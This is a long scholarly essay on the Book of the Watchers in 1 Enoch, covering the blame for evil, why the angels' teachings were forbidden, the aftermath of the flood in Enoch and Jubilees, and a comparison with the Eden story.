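The two orders of events conflict as they stand. In 6:1 the women are "beautiful and comely" without any help from the angels, and in 6:6 all two hundred angels, including Asael, come down together. Wright suggests that the emphasis on the women's beauty may reflect Asael's lessons in eye paint and jewellery. That would reconcile the passages, but chapter 6 doesn't mention ornaments.

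### Shemihazah and Asael

The oath on Mount Hermon commits the other angels to marrying women too, so Shemihazah will not have to answer for the marriages alone. Yet in 10:8 God tells Raphael to write all the sins against Asael, who was not their leader and whom the archangels have not accused of marrying.

The phrase "all the sins" may mean that Asael's teaching made the other sins possible, which fits the order of events in Syncellus's version of 8:1. It can't mean that he acted alone, because God goes on to condemn Shemihazah and his companions for defiling themselves with women.

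Hanson explained the sentence through the ritual in Leviticus 16. A priest loads a whole people's sins onto one goat, much as God charges every sin to one angel, and both the goat and Asael end up in the desert. The stories do resemble each other, but the angel's name is weak evidence for Hanson's explanation. Wright finds that the Aramaic manuscripts have Asael and the Greek usually have Azael. The Ge'ez has Azazel from 8:1 onwards, but the tenth chief in 6:7 is still Asael. Azazel, the name in Leviticus, therefore probably entered the text later. Nickelsburg and Dimant rejected Hanson's theory that the Asael passages came from the ritual.

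### The people who learned the arts

Asael gives the lessons, but human beings make the swords, and by 8:2 they have "made their ways desolate". In Nickelsburg's text of 9:6, people also "were striving to learn" Asael's secrets. But Nickelsburg printed those words in angle brackets to show that he had reconstructed them, so they are weak evidence that people wanted to be taught.

The wives are harder to judge. Wright notes that nothing in the text suggests the angels took them by force, but little suggests that the women knew their husbands were angels.

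In chapters 1 to 5, the book's introduction, people bear a clearer share of the blame. According to Nickelsburg and VanderKam, the angels in these chapters introduced evil into the world, and sinful humans perpetrate it. The chapters contrast human beings with the stars and the seasons, which always do as God commands.

The Epistle of Enoch makes a much stronger statement in 98:4, quoted on intertextual.bible, where Enoch swears to sinners that "sin was not sent upon the earth, but man created it himself". To him, sin coming from elsewhere is as absurd as a mountain becoming a servant or a hill becoming a maidservant.

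Enoch is addressing the rich, and in the preceding verses he attacks them for parading in fine clothes and jewellery. A wealthy man who knew the story of Asael could have blamed the angel for his own jewellery, and the Epistle may be meant to rule out that excuse.

The verse only partly contradicts the Watchers' story. Nobody in chapters 6 to 11 sends sin to the earth, because the angels bring it on their own initiative. Enoch's denial could therefore just mean that God was not responsible, a point also made in Sirach, another Jewish book, according to intertextual.bible. But "man created it himself" is hard to reconcile with an angel who "has taught all iniquity". According to Nickelsburg and VanderKam, the Epistle once concluded an earlier form of the collection. At least one ancient editor was therefore willing to include both explanations.

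### The women

In chapters 6 and 7 the author doesn't accuse the women of anything. The angels see them, choose them and teach them. Even in Syncellus's clause, the men make the ornaments, and the "they" who lead the holy ones astray could be the men, their daughters or both.

The *Testament of Reuben* removes that doubt. It is written as the last words of Jacob's eldest son, who in Genesis 35:22 sleeps with his father's concubine. In a passage that Reed includes among ancient retellings of the story, Reuben tells his children to stop their wives and daughters from adorning their heads and faces. He says women "charmed the Watchers" in this way before the flood. The angels kept looking at the women and became full of desire. They then took the form of men and appeared to the women, who were in bed with their husbands. The women lusted after these apparitions and gave birth to giants.

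In this version, the angels don't need to touch the women. That removes the difficulty of angels fathering children, but it makes the women's desire part of the cause. Asael's role is also gone, so nobody teaches the women to adorn themselves and no teacher shares the blame. The Watchers are still guilty of lust, but in his practical advice Reuben tells men how to control the women in their households.

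Later storytellers also blamed women. In *Pirke de Rabbi Eliezer*, a Jewish work of perhaps the eighth or ninth century, the angels go astray after women of Cain's family who walk about naked with painted eyes. These retellings show how readers came to blame women, but they are poor evidence for what the Book of the Watchers' author thought. The only support for that view in the book itself is the disputed clause in 8:1.

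### God

The archangels come close to blaming God in 9:11, where they complain that he foresaw the crime, permits it and has given them no orders. They have already said in 9:7 that God gave Shemihazah, the ringleader, authority over his companions.

Nickelsburg reads the speech as a pointed statement of the problem of evil, the question of how a good and all-powerful God can allow suffering. He thinks it also affirms God's control of events. Wright suggests the closing lines may be an attempt to keep God separate from the source of evil. They clear God of starting the trouble but not of letting it go on, which is the archangels' complaint.

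God ends the delay by giving orders, but he doesn't explain it. Newsom found something closer to an answer in chapters 17 to 19, where Enoch travels to the edges of the world and sees how God has arranged it. She compared this journey to the tours on which ancient kings showed visitors their wealth and strength, as Hezekiah does for envoys from Babylon in 2 Kings 20. A tour like that might convince Enoch that God is in charge, but it wouldn't tell him why God had waited.

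### One view of blame or several

Most of these verses are consistent if more than one party can be guilty of the same disaster. The angels start it, people continue it, and God allows it for a time before he acts. Chapters 1 to 5 come closest to this view.

Chapters 12 to 16 are harder to include. There the Watchers' main offence is mixing flesh with spirit, and the spirits of the dead giants keep tormenting people until the last judgment. Humans are mostly victims, as in the marriage story.

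God's sentence in 10:8 doesn't work as a careful division of guilt if "all the sins" includes those that people committed with Asael's weapons. It makes more sense as a judge's condemnation of the worst offender. Verse 98:4, in the Epistle, may not be a careful division either, since Enoch is threatening rich men there and has no reason to mention anyone else's share.

Nickelsburg thought it inconsistent to present the angels as the perpetrators of evil and also hold human beings responsible. According to Wright, Collins replied that this is a problem only if both ideas came from the same source. Corrie Molenberg argued in 1984 that the two strands were never separate traditions, but reflect changing ideas about sin among Jews. Either theory could explain how the inconsistency arose, but it remains in the finished book.

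The Book of the Watchers therefore does not assign blame consistently, but it always traces the trouble to the angels' descent from heaven. It never suggests that people would have ruined the earth if the angels had stayed there.

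## What made the knowledge forbidden

The Watchers brought trouble down from heaven, and some of it came through their lessons. But the book never explains what was wrong with teaching people to make bracelets or follow the moon. In Genesis God bans the fruit of one tree before anyone eats it. Chapters 6 to 11 of 1 Enoch contain no such ban, and readers learn that the arts were off limits only when the archangels complain about them. "Forbidden" could mean at least five things here:

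- The art is bad in itself, so nobody should teach or practise it.
- The art may be harmless, but the teacher had no authority to pass it on.
- God meant people to have it later, and it came too early.
- What people received was partial or worthless.
- The knowledge was sound, and people misused it.

A lesson could be forbidden for more than one of these reasons, but each reason has different consequences. If spells are bad in themselves, a loyal angel would have been just as wrong to teach them. If the Watchers only lacked permission, an angel who had it could have taught the same lesson. If they were only too early, they should have waited.

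### The archangels' charges

The charge against Asael in 9:6 mixes two of these meanings. He "has taught all iniquity on the earth", which condemns the lessons themselves. He has also revealed "the eternal mysteries that are in heaven", which is closer to praise of what he taught, since heaven presumably wouldn't keep wicked knowledge. Nickelsburg's reconstructed words about people striving to learn these mysteries also imply that the mysteries were worth having. In this half of the verse, Asael's offence is giving away something that belonged in heaven. Two verses later, the archangels return to the content of the teaching, saying that Shemihazah's angels revealed "all sins" and taught charms that make people hate each other. Such charms have no obvious proper use.

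The answer may depend on the art. Deuteronomy 18 bans divination, sorcery and spells, so Jewish readers already had a law against most of what the angels teach in 8:3. But in Exodus 31 God gives Bezalel the skill to work gold, silver and bronze and to cut gems for the tabernacle, Israel's portable shrine, which had blue, purple and scarlet curtains. A reader who knew that chapter would have found it hard to believe that goldsmithing and dyeing were evil. Even swords have a good use elsewhere in 1 Enoch. In the Dream Visions (90:19), the sheep, who represent Israel, receive a large sword and go out to kill the wild beasts.

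Misuse explains the crafts better. In 8:1 Asael shows people how to work metal, and they make ornaments and go wrong. According to 10:8, "the deeds of the teachings of Asael" made the earth desolate, and those deeds could be his pupils'. But Asael taught "every instrument of war", so he could expect his pupils to use what he taught them to fight. Misuse also explains the punishment poorly, because God would have had less reason to bind Asael in the dark and ascribe all the sins to him if people had simply misused good knowledge.

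### What the Watchers knew

God comes closest to explaining why the knowledge was forbidden in 16:3, near the end of the message that Enoch must take to the Watchers. He tells them what kind of secret they knew, but the manuscripts differ on what he says. *Beyond Revealed Wisdom and Apocalyptic Epistemology* (Reed, 2006) compares the main versions.

| Version of 16:3 | What had God revealed to the Watchers? | What did they know? |
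|---|---|---|
| Ge'ez | Not the hidden things, or not yet | "Worthless secrets" |
| Greek (Codex Panopolitanus, fifth or sixth century) | Not every secret | Secrets nobody had revealed to them, and secrets "from God" |
| Matthew Black's reconstruction (1985) | Every secret | "Unspeakable secrets" |
| Nickelsburg's reconstruction (2001) | No mystery | "A stolen mystery" |

The versions differ on the nature of the offence, but the rest of the verse is much the same in all of them. The Watchers hard-heartedly told the women what they knew, and women and men multiplied evils on the earth.

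In Black's version, which follows the Greek, the Watchers knew everything known in heaven and were entitled to know it. "Unspeakable" presumably means that they should have kept this knowledge to themselves, so their offence was revealing it. In Nickelsburg's version they had no right to the knowledge in the first place, so they were also thieves. In Reed's translations, neither the Ge'ez nor the Greek has the word "stolen", but in the Greek the angels know secrets that nobody had revealed to them, which is close to theft.

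The Ge'ez text gives the knowledge less value. In Charles's older English translation (1917) of *1 Enoch 16*, God tells the Watchers that they had "not yet" learned all the mysteries and that the ones they knew were "worthless". This is the best evidence in the book that people received something partial or second-rate. But the secrets, such as how to make swords, worked and did a great deal of damage, so "worthless" is hard to accept. Another translation, which Orlov quotes, has "rejected" mysteries. That is easier to accept, since God might reject an art that works.

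Reed thinks the Ge'ez reading is also the later one, and that the text probably first said the angels had access to all knowledge before someone changed it to say they had no real knowledge. Later translations of Ezekiel 28:3 similarly play down how much the fallen king of Tyre had known. A copyist might well have been uncomfortable with sinners who knew all of God's secrets, but it is harder to see why anyone would have changed a text that said they knew only worthless ones. The Greek also fits better with 9:6, which describes the mysteries as eternal and heavenly. This evidence isn't proof, but it makes "worthless" a weak guide to what the author meant, even though that is what readers in Ethiopia found in the verse.

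Of the five meanings, the idea that the knowledge came too early has the least support in the text. The words "not yet" in Charles's translation might suggest it, but they concern what the angels had learned, and God doesn't say that people would have received the same secrets later. Enoch says in 1:2 that his own vision concerns a distant generation, but the Book of the Watchers contains nothing comparable about swords or spells.

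### The same sky from two teachers

Astronomy is the hardest case because angels teach it twice in 1 Enoch. In 8:3, lessons about the stars, the sun and the moon are among the teachings that contribute to the disaster. In chapters 72 to 82, the Book of the Luminaries, the angel Uriel shows Enoch how the same bodies move, and Enoch teaches this to his son Methuselah without anyone objecting.

Uriel's lesson is mostly about the calendar. The sun enters and leaves the sky through a series of gates, and the year has twelve months of thirty days. Four extra days, one for each season, bring the total to 364. Each season lasts exactly thirteen weeks, so a festival falls on the same day of the week every year. Uriel warns that people go wrong by not counting the four extra days. In 82:4 Enoch blesses the righteous, who do not sin "like the sinners in numbering all the days". So a person can sin by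 knowing too little about the sky, and astronomy can't be bad in itself, at least in these chapters.

That author did not write chapter 8. Reed (2004) explains in *Heavenly Ascent, Angelic Descent, and the Transmission of Knowledge* that the parts of 1 Enoch began as independent works, so the two writers might have disagreed. But the Book of the Watchers also approves of studying the sky. In 2:1 Enoch tells his audience to observe how the lights of heaven rise and set on time and never break their order. Whoever compiled the book was content to include that advice six chapters before Kokabel's lessons.

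Perhaps the two lessons only look alike. Kokabel taught omens, while Uriel taught the calendar, and a reader could reject omens and still need a calendar. Jubilees seems to make this distinction in 8:3, which says that the Watchers' teaching concerned "the omens of the sun and moon and stars", and that a man who copied it down sinned. The vocabulary of 1 Enoch is less clear. Uriel also shows Enoch a "sign" in 75:3, and 82:16 lists the "signs of the days" for one season, including heat, sweat, the wheat harvest and roses. These signs describe a time of year and do not predict the death of a king, so the lessons do differ. But chapter 8 doesn't explain the difference, so readers would have had to notice it themselves.

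The other possibility is that the teacher makes the difference. Stone argues that in these books what a human or angel can know depends on "his measure of righteousness". Enoch becomes almost an angel and learns heavenly secrets. The Watchers sink towards the earth, and what they knew in heaven turns into magic, divination and misapplied metalworking. Several other subjects come in pairs, as astronomy does:

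- Baraqel teaches the signs of lightning, and in 41:3 Enoch learns the secrets of lightning and thunder.
- Asael shows people the metals of the earth, and in chapter 52 Enoch sees mountains made of metal.
- Kasbeel reveals a powerful oath to other angels, and in chapter 69 Enoch learns how an oath holds up the sky and keeps the sea behind its sand.

However, no loyal angel in 1 Enoch teaches Enoch the worst of the arts, such as forging a sword, casting a spell or painting an eyelid. If only the teacher mattered, approved lessons in these arts should have been as easy to imagine as approved lessons in astronomy. 1 Enoch apparently treats some of the arts as unsuitable for Enoch whoever teaches them.

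Reed's explanation is broader than Stone's. In chapters 12 to 16, heavenly and earthly knowledge are separate realms, and it is dangerous to connect them without God's guidance. The Watchers come down on their own initiative and tell what they know, whereas Enoch goes up because God has called him and brings back a message God has told him to deliver. Angels can even reveal secrets to people on earth if God sends them, as he sends Sariel to warn Noah about the flood.

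On this view, all the lessons were forbidden because the Watchers had no authority to give them. This is the only one of the five meanings that covers everything on the list, from charms to the phases of the moon. It doesn't fully explain the charms, which would have been wrong even if Uriel had taught them.

Reed also suggests how the mixed attitude arose. Chapters 6 to 11 may come from scribes who, like the author of Ecclesiastes, distrusted inquiry into hidden things. Later editors who valued such inquiry may have added Enoch as an example of how to do it properly. That would explain why chapters 6 to 11 never mention a good way to learn about heaven. No separate copy of those chapters exists to test the idea.

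### Guardians of the law of the stars

Orlov offers a more ambitious explanation, that the Watchers betrayed a trust. He builds on Nickelsburg's view that their chiefs had once kept the sun, moon and weather in order. The Norwegian scholar Helge Kvanvig similarly wrote that the Watchers could teach the secrets because they had been "the guardians of the cosmic order".

In chapter 82, four leaders of the loyal angels are in charge of the seasons, twelve of the months and 360 of the individual days, and they "keep watch" so that the stars appear on time. The Watchers have a similar chain of command, with Shemihazah at the top and a chief for every ten angels.

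The name for these arrangements in 82:9 is "the law of the stars". The law fixes where and when each star sets, and the Ge'ez word for it can also mean "covenant". Breaking it is a crime, and in chapter 18 Enoch sees stars rolling in fire, bound by God for ten thousand years, because they "did not come out in their appointed times". In chapter 106, the Watchers themselves break God's word "from the covenant of heaven".

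Orlov concludes that the Watchers broke this law when they left their posts, before they had taught anyone anything. They also damaged the law, because in Orlov's reading it consisted of the angels' own movements rather than a separate text. He takes the "worthless secrets" of 16:3 to be heavenly knowledge that the angels had embodied and then spoiled by falling. On this reading, Enoch repairs the damage by measuring and recording the paths of the stars.

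The early part of this argument is stronger than the end. Orlov admits that the early Enochic books never say what posts the Watchers held, but later readers connected the angels' fall with neglected duties. Justin Martyr, a Christian writer of the second century CE, says that God had entrusted angels with "the care of humankind and the things under heaven", and that they broke this order when they slept with women. Athenagoras, writing around 176–180, says that they mismanaged what God had entrusted to them. Reed thinks both men drew on the Book of the Watchers, although Athenagoras may have known it only through Justin. They show that ancient readers could understand the story this way, but they wrote some four centuries after it.

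There are three objections to the idea that the law itself was damaged:

- The stars in chapter 18 may not be the Watchers. Their crime is being late, and in 19:1 Uriel points out "the angels who mingled with the women" as a separate group.
- The sky seems to go on working. In chapter 2 the lights of heaven still keep their order, and Uriel's calendar would be useless if they didn't. Chapter 80 does predict that the moon and many of the stars' leaders will go astray "in the days of the sinners". But VanderKam thinks this chapter is a later addition, and it is not clear that those days are the ones before the flood.
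- "Worthless" is the reading of the Ge'ez, which Reed considers secondary. With the Greek text, the Watchers' secrets come from God and are in perfectly good condition.

A more modest version survives these objections. An angel who ran the moon for God and then explained it to his wife has abused his position, even if the moon is unaffected. This version fits Sahriel and Kokabel well, and also the rules about authority in chapters 12 to 16. It fits Asael less well, because no verse puts him in charge of metals or eye paint.

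### How later writers chose

Later writers who retold the story usually settled on one or two of the five meanings.

In Jubilees, angelic teaching is good at first. The Watchers come down to teach people to "do judgment and uprightness" (4:15), and three verses later Enoch learns the calendar from angels, one of whom narrates the book. Jubilees condemns the reading of omens, which was not part of teaching uprightness. Lactantius, a fourth-century Christian, developed this version. In his account, God sends the angels to protect and improve the human race, and the devil gradually corrupts the angels. Lactantius credits them with astrology, soothsaying, necromancy and magic but leaves out Asael's metals and cosmetics. This makes the story simpler, because he thought everything left on the list was wicked in itself.

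Clement of Alexandria, who wrote around 200 CE, is the main source for the idea that the knowledge came too early. In the *Stromata*, a long work on Christianity and Greek learning, he says that the fallen angels told women secrets that the other angels kept "until the coming of the Lord". On this account, God had always meant people to have this knowledge, and the loyal angels differed from the fallen ones mainly in waiting to share it.

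Clement wanted to defend Greek philosophy. Some Christians of his day said it came from Satan, and others said it came from powers that had descended from heaven. He accepted that fallen angels had taught it, but argued that if they had stolen it from heaven, some of it must be true. He compared philosophy to the fire Prometheus stole, "a slender spark capable of being fanned into flame", and added that God turned the theft to good use.

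Clement's argument that loyal angels were saving the secrets for Christ to reveal depends on which text of 16:3 he knew. He seems to paraphrase a form of the verse like the surviving Greek, where the secrets come from God. The Ge'ez calls them worthless, so a reader of that version could not have made his argument. Clement also changed what the sinful angels taught. In this passage their disclosures lead to the doctrine of Providence, God's care for the world, and he does not mention weapons. Elsewhere he says they taught astronomy and divination, but he doesn't suggest that Christ's coming made divination acceptable.

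His contemporary Tertullian was much less generous. In *On the Apparel of Women*, where he blames the angels for jewellery and eye make-up, he says that they also revealed metalworking, the properties of herbs, enchantments and the interpretation of the stars. He judges the arts by their teachers, reasoning that sinners could never have taught anything that led to virtue. This goes further than the Book of the Watchers, which has an approved astronomy as well as a forbidden one. Applied consistently, the argument would also condemn metalworking and herbal medicine, but Tertullian was not asking Christians to give up knives and medicine. He applies it mainly to women's clothes and ornaments, which he disliked for other reasons.

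Cyprian, a bishop of Carthage in the next generation, argued that God "neither made the sheep scarlet or purple", so people who dye wool are altering what God made. This argument would make dyeing wrong even if no angel had taught it, but it is hard to reconcile with the dyed curtains that God orders in Exodus.

Zosimus, who wrote around 300 CE, had more at stake because he was an alchemist. In a passage that Syncellus preserved and Reed includes among the ancient retellings, he reports from "ancient and divine scriptures" that angels lusted after women and taught them "all the works of nature". He says the angels had to stay outside heaven because what they taught was wicked and did nothing for the soul. That last phrase makes the meaning of "worthless" clearer than the Ge'ez does, since knowledge of nature might work well in a furnace without helping the soul. Zosimus then traces alchemy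 to the same angels. He says their first teaching about it was in a book called Chemeu, which gave alchemy its name.

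## The binding, the flood and what outlived them

Zosimus practised an art that he traced to the Watchers, although in the story God had long since locked the angels up and drowned almost everyone they had taught. Other ancient readers could also have noticed that the forbidden arts had survived, since they lived among swords, eye paint and astrologers. God could have stopped the teachers, destroyed the pupils, erased the knowledge, or given people a cure for the harm. In the Book of the Watchers he mostly does the first two. In Jubilees he also provides a cure for part of the harm, but nobody in either book erases the knowledge.

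### The four orders

In chapter 10 of *The Book of the Watchers*, God gives each of the four archangels a task.

Sariel must rescue Noah by telling him to hide, warning him that a deluge will destroy everything on earth, and teaching him how to survive it. God himself is sending the flood, and the rescue succeeds, because Noah lives and has descendants. The task also makes Sariel a teacher. In the Dream Visions' retelling, the angel teaches Noah "a mystery", the word Nickelsburg and VanderKam also use for the Watchers' secrets.

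Raphael must tie Asael hand and foot, throw him onto jagged stones in a desert pit at Doudael, and cover his face so that he sees no light. On the day of judgment Asael will go into the fire. The binding ends his teaching, but Raphael must also heal the earth, so that not all people perish "because of the mystery that the watchers told and taught their sons" (10:7). This verse presents the teaching as a threat to the whole human race more clearly than any other in the book.

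God tells Raphael, whose name means "God heals", to heal the earth and announce that it will recover. The verse compares the damage to a plague but doesn't explain how Raphael should heal it. God doesn't tell him to collect the swords or make people forget the spells. The order succeeded if its aim was only to keep humanity from dying out, but if the aim was to free people from the effects of what they had learned, it had not succeeded by the author's time.

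Gabriel must destroy the giants by sending them to war against one another, to stop them killing and eating people. Goff observes in *When Monsters Walked the Earth* that 1 Enoch greatly expands what Genesis 6 says about the giants and their violence. The order succeeds in destroying at least the giants' bodies. In 14:6, where the text is uncertain, Enoch tells the Watchers that their sons will fall "by the sword", so God apparently ends the violence with one of the weapons Asael taught people to make.

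God orders Michael to make Shemihazah and his companions watch their sons die, then to bind the angels in the valleys of the earth for seventy generations, until the last judgment. This ends their marriages and their teaching. Michael must also destroy the giants' spirits and remove all wickedness from the earth. Afterwards every vine will yield a thousand jugs of wine, everyone will become righteous, and God will never send another scourge.

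None of that had happened when the author wrote, as the course guide from St. Mary's University points out. The guide explains that writers of apocalypses expected the end of the world to follow the pattern of its beginning. On that reading, the renewal belongs to the final judgment, and Noah's flood was a preview of it. This is probably right, but chapter 10 moves from the flood to the final judgment without a break, so it is hard to tell which parts of the order Michael was supposed to carry out at once.

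Later writers assigned the tasks in chapter 10 of 1 Enoch differently. The table compares that chapter with the Dream Visions, as translated in *Selections from 1 Enoch*, and with chapter 5 of *The Book of Jubilees*.

| Target | 1 Enoch 10 | Dream Visions 88–89 | Jubilees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | Sariel warns and teaches him | An angel teaches him a mystery | God orders him to build the ark |
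| Asael | Raphael binds him in the desert | An angel throws the first star into a dark abyss | Not mentioned |
| Giants | Gabriel sets them at war | An angel gives them a sword; the survivors drown | God sends his sword and they kill one another |
| Other Watchers | Michael binds them for seventy generations | An angel binds the other stars in an abyss | Angels tie them up in the depths of the earth |

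In chapter 10 God never says which of the Watchers' crimes the flood is meant to deal with. Its purpose is clearer in the Dream Visions, where it drowns the giants who are still alive.

### Why God refuses the petition

The Watchers are still free when they ask Enoch to write to God for them. They want long life for their sons, the giants, but God has already told Gabriel that no petition from the fathers will succeed and that the giants should not expect to live even five hundred years. Enoch's vision confirms that the judgment is final.

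God still gives reasons for the refusal. The first is that angels should plead for people, as the four archangels do in chapter 9. Enoch also pleads for people in the Dream Visions, begging God not to wipe out all human flesh, and God spares Noah's family. God also charges the Watchers with abandoning heaven, defiling themselves with women and passing on the stolen mystery. Asael receives a separate refusal in 13:2, based only on what he revealed.

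The Watchers' petition would not have helped any of the victims. The giants would have killed more people if they had lived longer, and forgiving the angels would not have undone their teaching. God doesn't make this argument, but he does describe the evils as still multiplying. The Watchers don't offer to repair any of the harm, and it isn't clear that they could have.

### The giants' spirits

God's reply also reveals a flaw in Gabriel's solution. The giants had heavenly fathers and human mothers, and when their bodies die, spirits come out of them. Spirits live where they began, and these began on earth, so they have to stay there. According to 15:11 they attack people, wrestle with them and, in Nickelsburg's reconstruction, cause illnesses. They don't eat, but they are always thirsty. They will continue "without (incurring) judgment" until the last day.

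Killing the giants therefore stopped them from devouring people, but their spirits began a new kind of harm. The spirits have no bodies, so they can't kill one another as the giants could, and none of the four archangels returns to deal with them.

This is hard to reconcile with 10:15, where God tells Michael to destroy the same spirits. Michael may be meant to do it at the end of time, with the rest of the renewal. Or the writer of chapters 12 to 16 may have seen that people still fell ill and blamed demons, and changed the outcome to match.

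Even the angels' imprisonment may be incomplete. In 19:1 Uriel shows Enoch the angels who slept with women and says that "their spirits" take many forms and lead people to sacrifice to demons. If these are the spirits of their sons, the verse agrees with chapter 15. If they are the angels' own spirits, part of each angel remains free. In Justin Martyr's version, the teaching continues after the angels' fall. In a passage that Reed includes among the ancient retellings, he says that the human race was then enslaved, partly through "magical writings" and partly through lessons in how to offer sacrifices.

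### A tenth left free

In Jubilees, the punishment at first looks like a complete success. In chapter 5, God judges all the guilty and gives his creatures "a new and righteous nature". *Rewritten Scripture*, a set of course notes, lists "no lingering contamination" among the features of this version of the flood. But while Noah is still alive, demons mislead, blind and kill his grandchildren.

In chapter 10 Noah reminds God that the Watchers were the fathers of these spirits and asks him to lock the spirits up. God orders his angels to imprison them all. Mastema, the spirits' leader, objects that human evil is great and that without some of them he can't do his work among people, so God lets him keep a tenth.

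In the Book of the Watchers the spirits remain at large, but in Jubilees God could remove them all and chooses to leave a tenth, who therefore act with his permission. VanderKam notes in his commentary *Jubilees* that God later subjects the other nations to evil spirits (15:31), so the ancient author evidently thought the spirits had a use. This account defends God's power better than his kindness, since Noah's grandchildren had already died.

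God also tells one of his angels to teach Noah how to use plants to treat the diseases the spirits cause, because he knows that they will not "contend fairly". Noah writes it all in a book, the spirits stop pursuing his children, and he leaves his books to his son Shem. *Israel's First Physician and Apothecary* (2018) examines this picture of Noah as a doctor whom angels trained to save his family.

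The herbal remedies in Noah's book resemble what the Watchers taught, which included the cutting of roots and plants. In a doctoral thesis on Jewish attitudes to medicine, Chrysovergi argues that 1 Enoch, Tobit, Ben Sira and Jubilees belong to a debate about whether it was proper to use medicine and consult physicians. A Jewish reader who felt uneasy about herbal remedies could have taken Noah's book as permission to use them.

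Noah's medicines treat the results of the angels' marriages, but they don't counter the angels' lessons or stop a demon from giving bad advice. A chapter later, the spirits help people make idols, and Mastema uses the spirits to spread bloodshed.

In the *Pseudo-Clementine Homilies*, a Christian work of about the fourth century, keeping God's law, rather than a remedy, protects people from the giants' spirits. God sends an angel to the spirits with a law forbidding them to trouble anyone who has not submitted to them, for example by sacrificing to them, shedding blood or eating forbidden meat.

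### The writing on the rock

Jubilees 8 has the clearest case of a lesson outliving its teachers. Cainan, Noah's great-grandson, learns to write from his father and goes looking for a place to build a city. He finds an inscription that "the ancients" had cut into a rock, containing the Watchers' teaching about omens in the sun, moon and stars. Cainan reads it, copies it and sins because of it. He tells nobody because he is afraid Noah will be angry.

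By this time the Watchers are in the depths of the earth and the flood has killed their pupils, but Cainan can bring the forbidden art back just by reading. Reading is a respectable skill in Jubilees, where Enoch is the first to learn writing.

Richard Bauckham, quoted in intertextual.bible's *Jubilees 4:15*, thinks the story was probably meant to show that Chaldean (Babylonian) astrology came from the Watchers. Jubilees doesn't trace how Cainan's copy was passed down, but its genealogy supports Bauckham. Cainan's son marries a daughter of Kesed, and Kesed's son Ur founds Ur of the Chaldeans. Some generations later, Abraham's grandfather Nahor learns there from his father to read the signs of the sky. The study *From Adam to Abraham* describes Cainan as a forefather of the Babylonians and contrasts their learning with Enoch's permitted astronomy, which was passed down separately.

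Josephus, a Jewish historian of the first century CE, tells a similar story with approval. In his *Antiquities*, virtuous descendants of Seth preserve their astronomical discoveries by carving them on monuments of stone and brick. *Translatio studii* compares the two accounts and explains that Josephus wanted to give biblical figures a leading part in the spread of culture, whereas the writer of Jubilees distrusted foreign wisdom. Both writers assume that an inscription can survive the flood, whether the astronomy it records is good or bad.

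Real monuments may have inspired the story of Cainan's rock. PaleoJudaica's *cuneiform inscriptions and aramaic* (2013) reproduces an argument that Cainan's inscription closely resembles those that the Babylonian kings Nebuchadnezzar and Nabonidus left on rocks in Lebanon, Jordan and Arabia. A Jewish traveller who could not read cuneiform might well have taken one for a manual of divination. The suggestion is attractive but hard to test, and unlike that traveller, Cainan reads the inscription without difficulty.

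Warfare returns after the flood in Jubilees 11:2, where Noah's descendants acquire weapons and "teach warfare to their sons". Jubilees mentions no inscription or other source from which they learned it. When Noah lists the causes of the flood in chapter 7, he names fornication, impurity and injustice, but not the angels' lessons. If the flood was sent for those reasons, there was no particular reason for it to erase what people knew.

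### What could be stopped

Both authors think God can stop a teacher, and in their accounts he does so by force. Some later Jewish storytellers were less sure that chains were enough. In a passage of the *Zohar*, a medieval mystical work that Reed also quotes, God binds the angels Uzza and Azael with iron in the mountains of darkness, and the two "would tell men celestial matters". If they did so after their capture, people were still going to them to learn while they were bound.

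God can also destroy the pupils, but only up to a point, because he wants the human race to continue. Any survivor might remember some of the teaching, and one who can read might find a written record of it. The Book of the Watchers doesn't explain how knowledge of metalworking or spells survived the flood. Jubilees explains only how the teaching about the stars did.

God never orders anyone to erase the knowledge. He tells Michael to cleanse the earth of "godlessness" and "impurities", but doesn't mention metalwork or the signs of the moon. In Jubilees, nobody destroys the inscribed rock or Cainan's copy. When these texts describe a lasting solution, God changes the people instead. In 1 Enoch 5:8 the chosen receive wisdom and "will sin no more", so they could presumably know metalwork without misusing it.

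Until then, a person can at least decline to use what he knows. In Jubilees 12 Abram, later Abraham, sits up all night watching the stars to find out how much rain the year will bring. He reflects that God controls the stars, the moon and the sun, and asks himself why he is investigating them. He prays for protection from the evil spirits that rule people's thoughts. Soon afterwards he copies his ancestors' Hebrew books and spends the six rainy months studying them, with an angel to explain the difficult parts.

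## The Eden story as a rival account of how evil began

The story of Adam and Eve is a better-known biblical account of how evil began than the story of the angels on Mount Hermon. It appears in Genesis three chapters before the verses behind the Watchers story, and Orlov calls it "strikingly different". Jews and Christians used both accounts for several centuries before the Eden story became the dominant one.

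### What happens in Genesis 2–3

God plants a garden in Eden and puts the man there to look after it. God lets him eat from any tree except the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and warns him that he will die on the day he eats from it (2:17). God makes the woman a few verses later, and Genesis has no scene in which anyone tells her the rule.

Eve already knows of God's ban when the serpent, the craftiest of the wild animals, asks whether it covers every tree. In the New Revised Standard Version, which RE Online's *Genesis 3* (2019) reproduces, she answers that it covers only one and adds "nor shall you touch it", which was not part of God's order to the man. The serpent tells her that she will not die if she eats the fruit. It says God knows that her eyes will open when she eats and she will be "like God, knowing good and evil". She sees that the fruit is good to eat, pleasant to look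 at and a way to become wise, so she eats some and gives some to her husband, who is with her.

Their eyes open, and they notice that they are naked. They sew fig leaves together and hide from God among the trees. When God questions them, the man blames the woman, and the woman says that the serpent tricked her. God condemns the serpent to crawl on its belly and eat dust. He tells the woman that childbirth will hurt and that her husband will rule over her. He curses the ground, so that the man will have to work it among thorns until he returns to the dust he came from. Then God makes the couple clothes out of skins and drives them out of the garden because, he says in Genesis 3:22, humans "have become like one of us" and might now eat from the tree of life and live forever. Cherubim and a flaming sword guard the way back.

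Almost everything the serpent says is true. Adam and Eve don't die the day they eat the fruit, and in Genesis 5 Adam lives to be 930. God himself confirms that they have gained the knowledge of good and evil. Readers who want God's warning to be true usually take it to mean that the couple became mortal that day or lost their closeness to God.

Genesis does not call the serpent Satan. That link comes from Revelation 12:9 and 20:2, which the Revised Standard Version lists as cross-references at Genesis 3:1. The word "sin" first appears in Genesis 4:7, when God warns Cain.

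### Six points of comparison

| | Genesis 2–3 | 1 Enoch 6–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Who breaks the rule? | The woman and the man | Two hundred angels |
| Who was forbidden what? | God forbids the man one fruit in advance, and the woman knows the rule | No ban in advance; God later condemns the angels for taking wives and revealing a heavenly mystery |
| What do people learn? | Good and evil, and that they are naked | Metalwork, weapons, cosmetics, spells, omens |
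| Is anyone deceived? | The woman says that the serpent tricked her | Nobody complains of a trick, and the lessons work |
| How does the harm spread? | Pain, hard work and death become part of human life | Giants kill, pupils use the arts, and the giants' spirits attack people |
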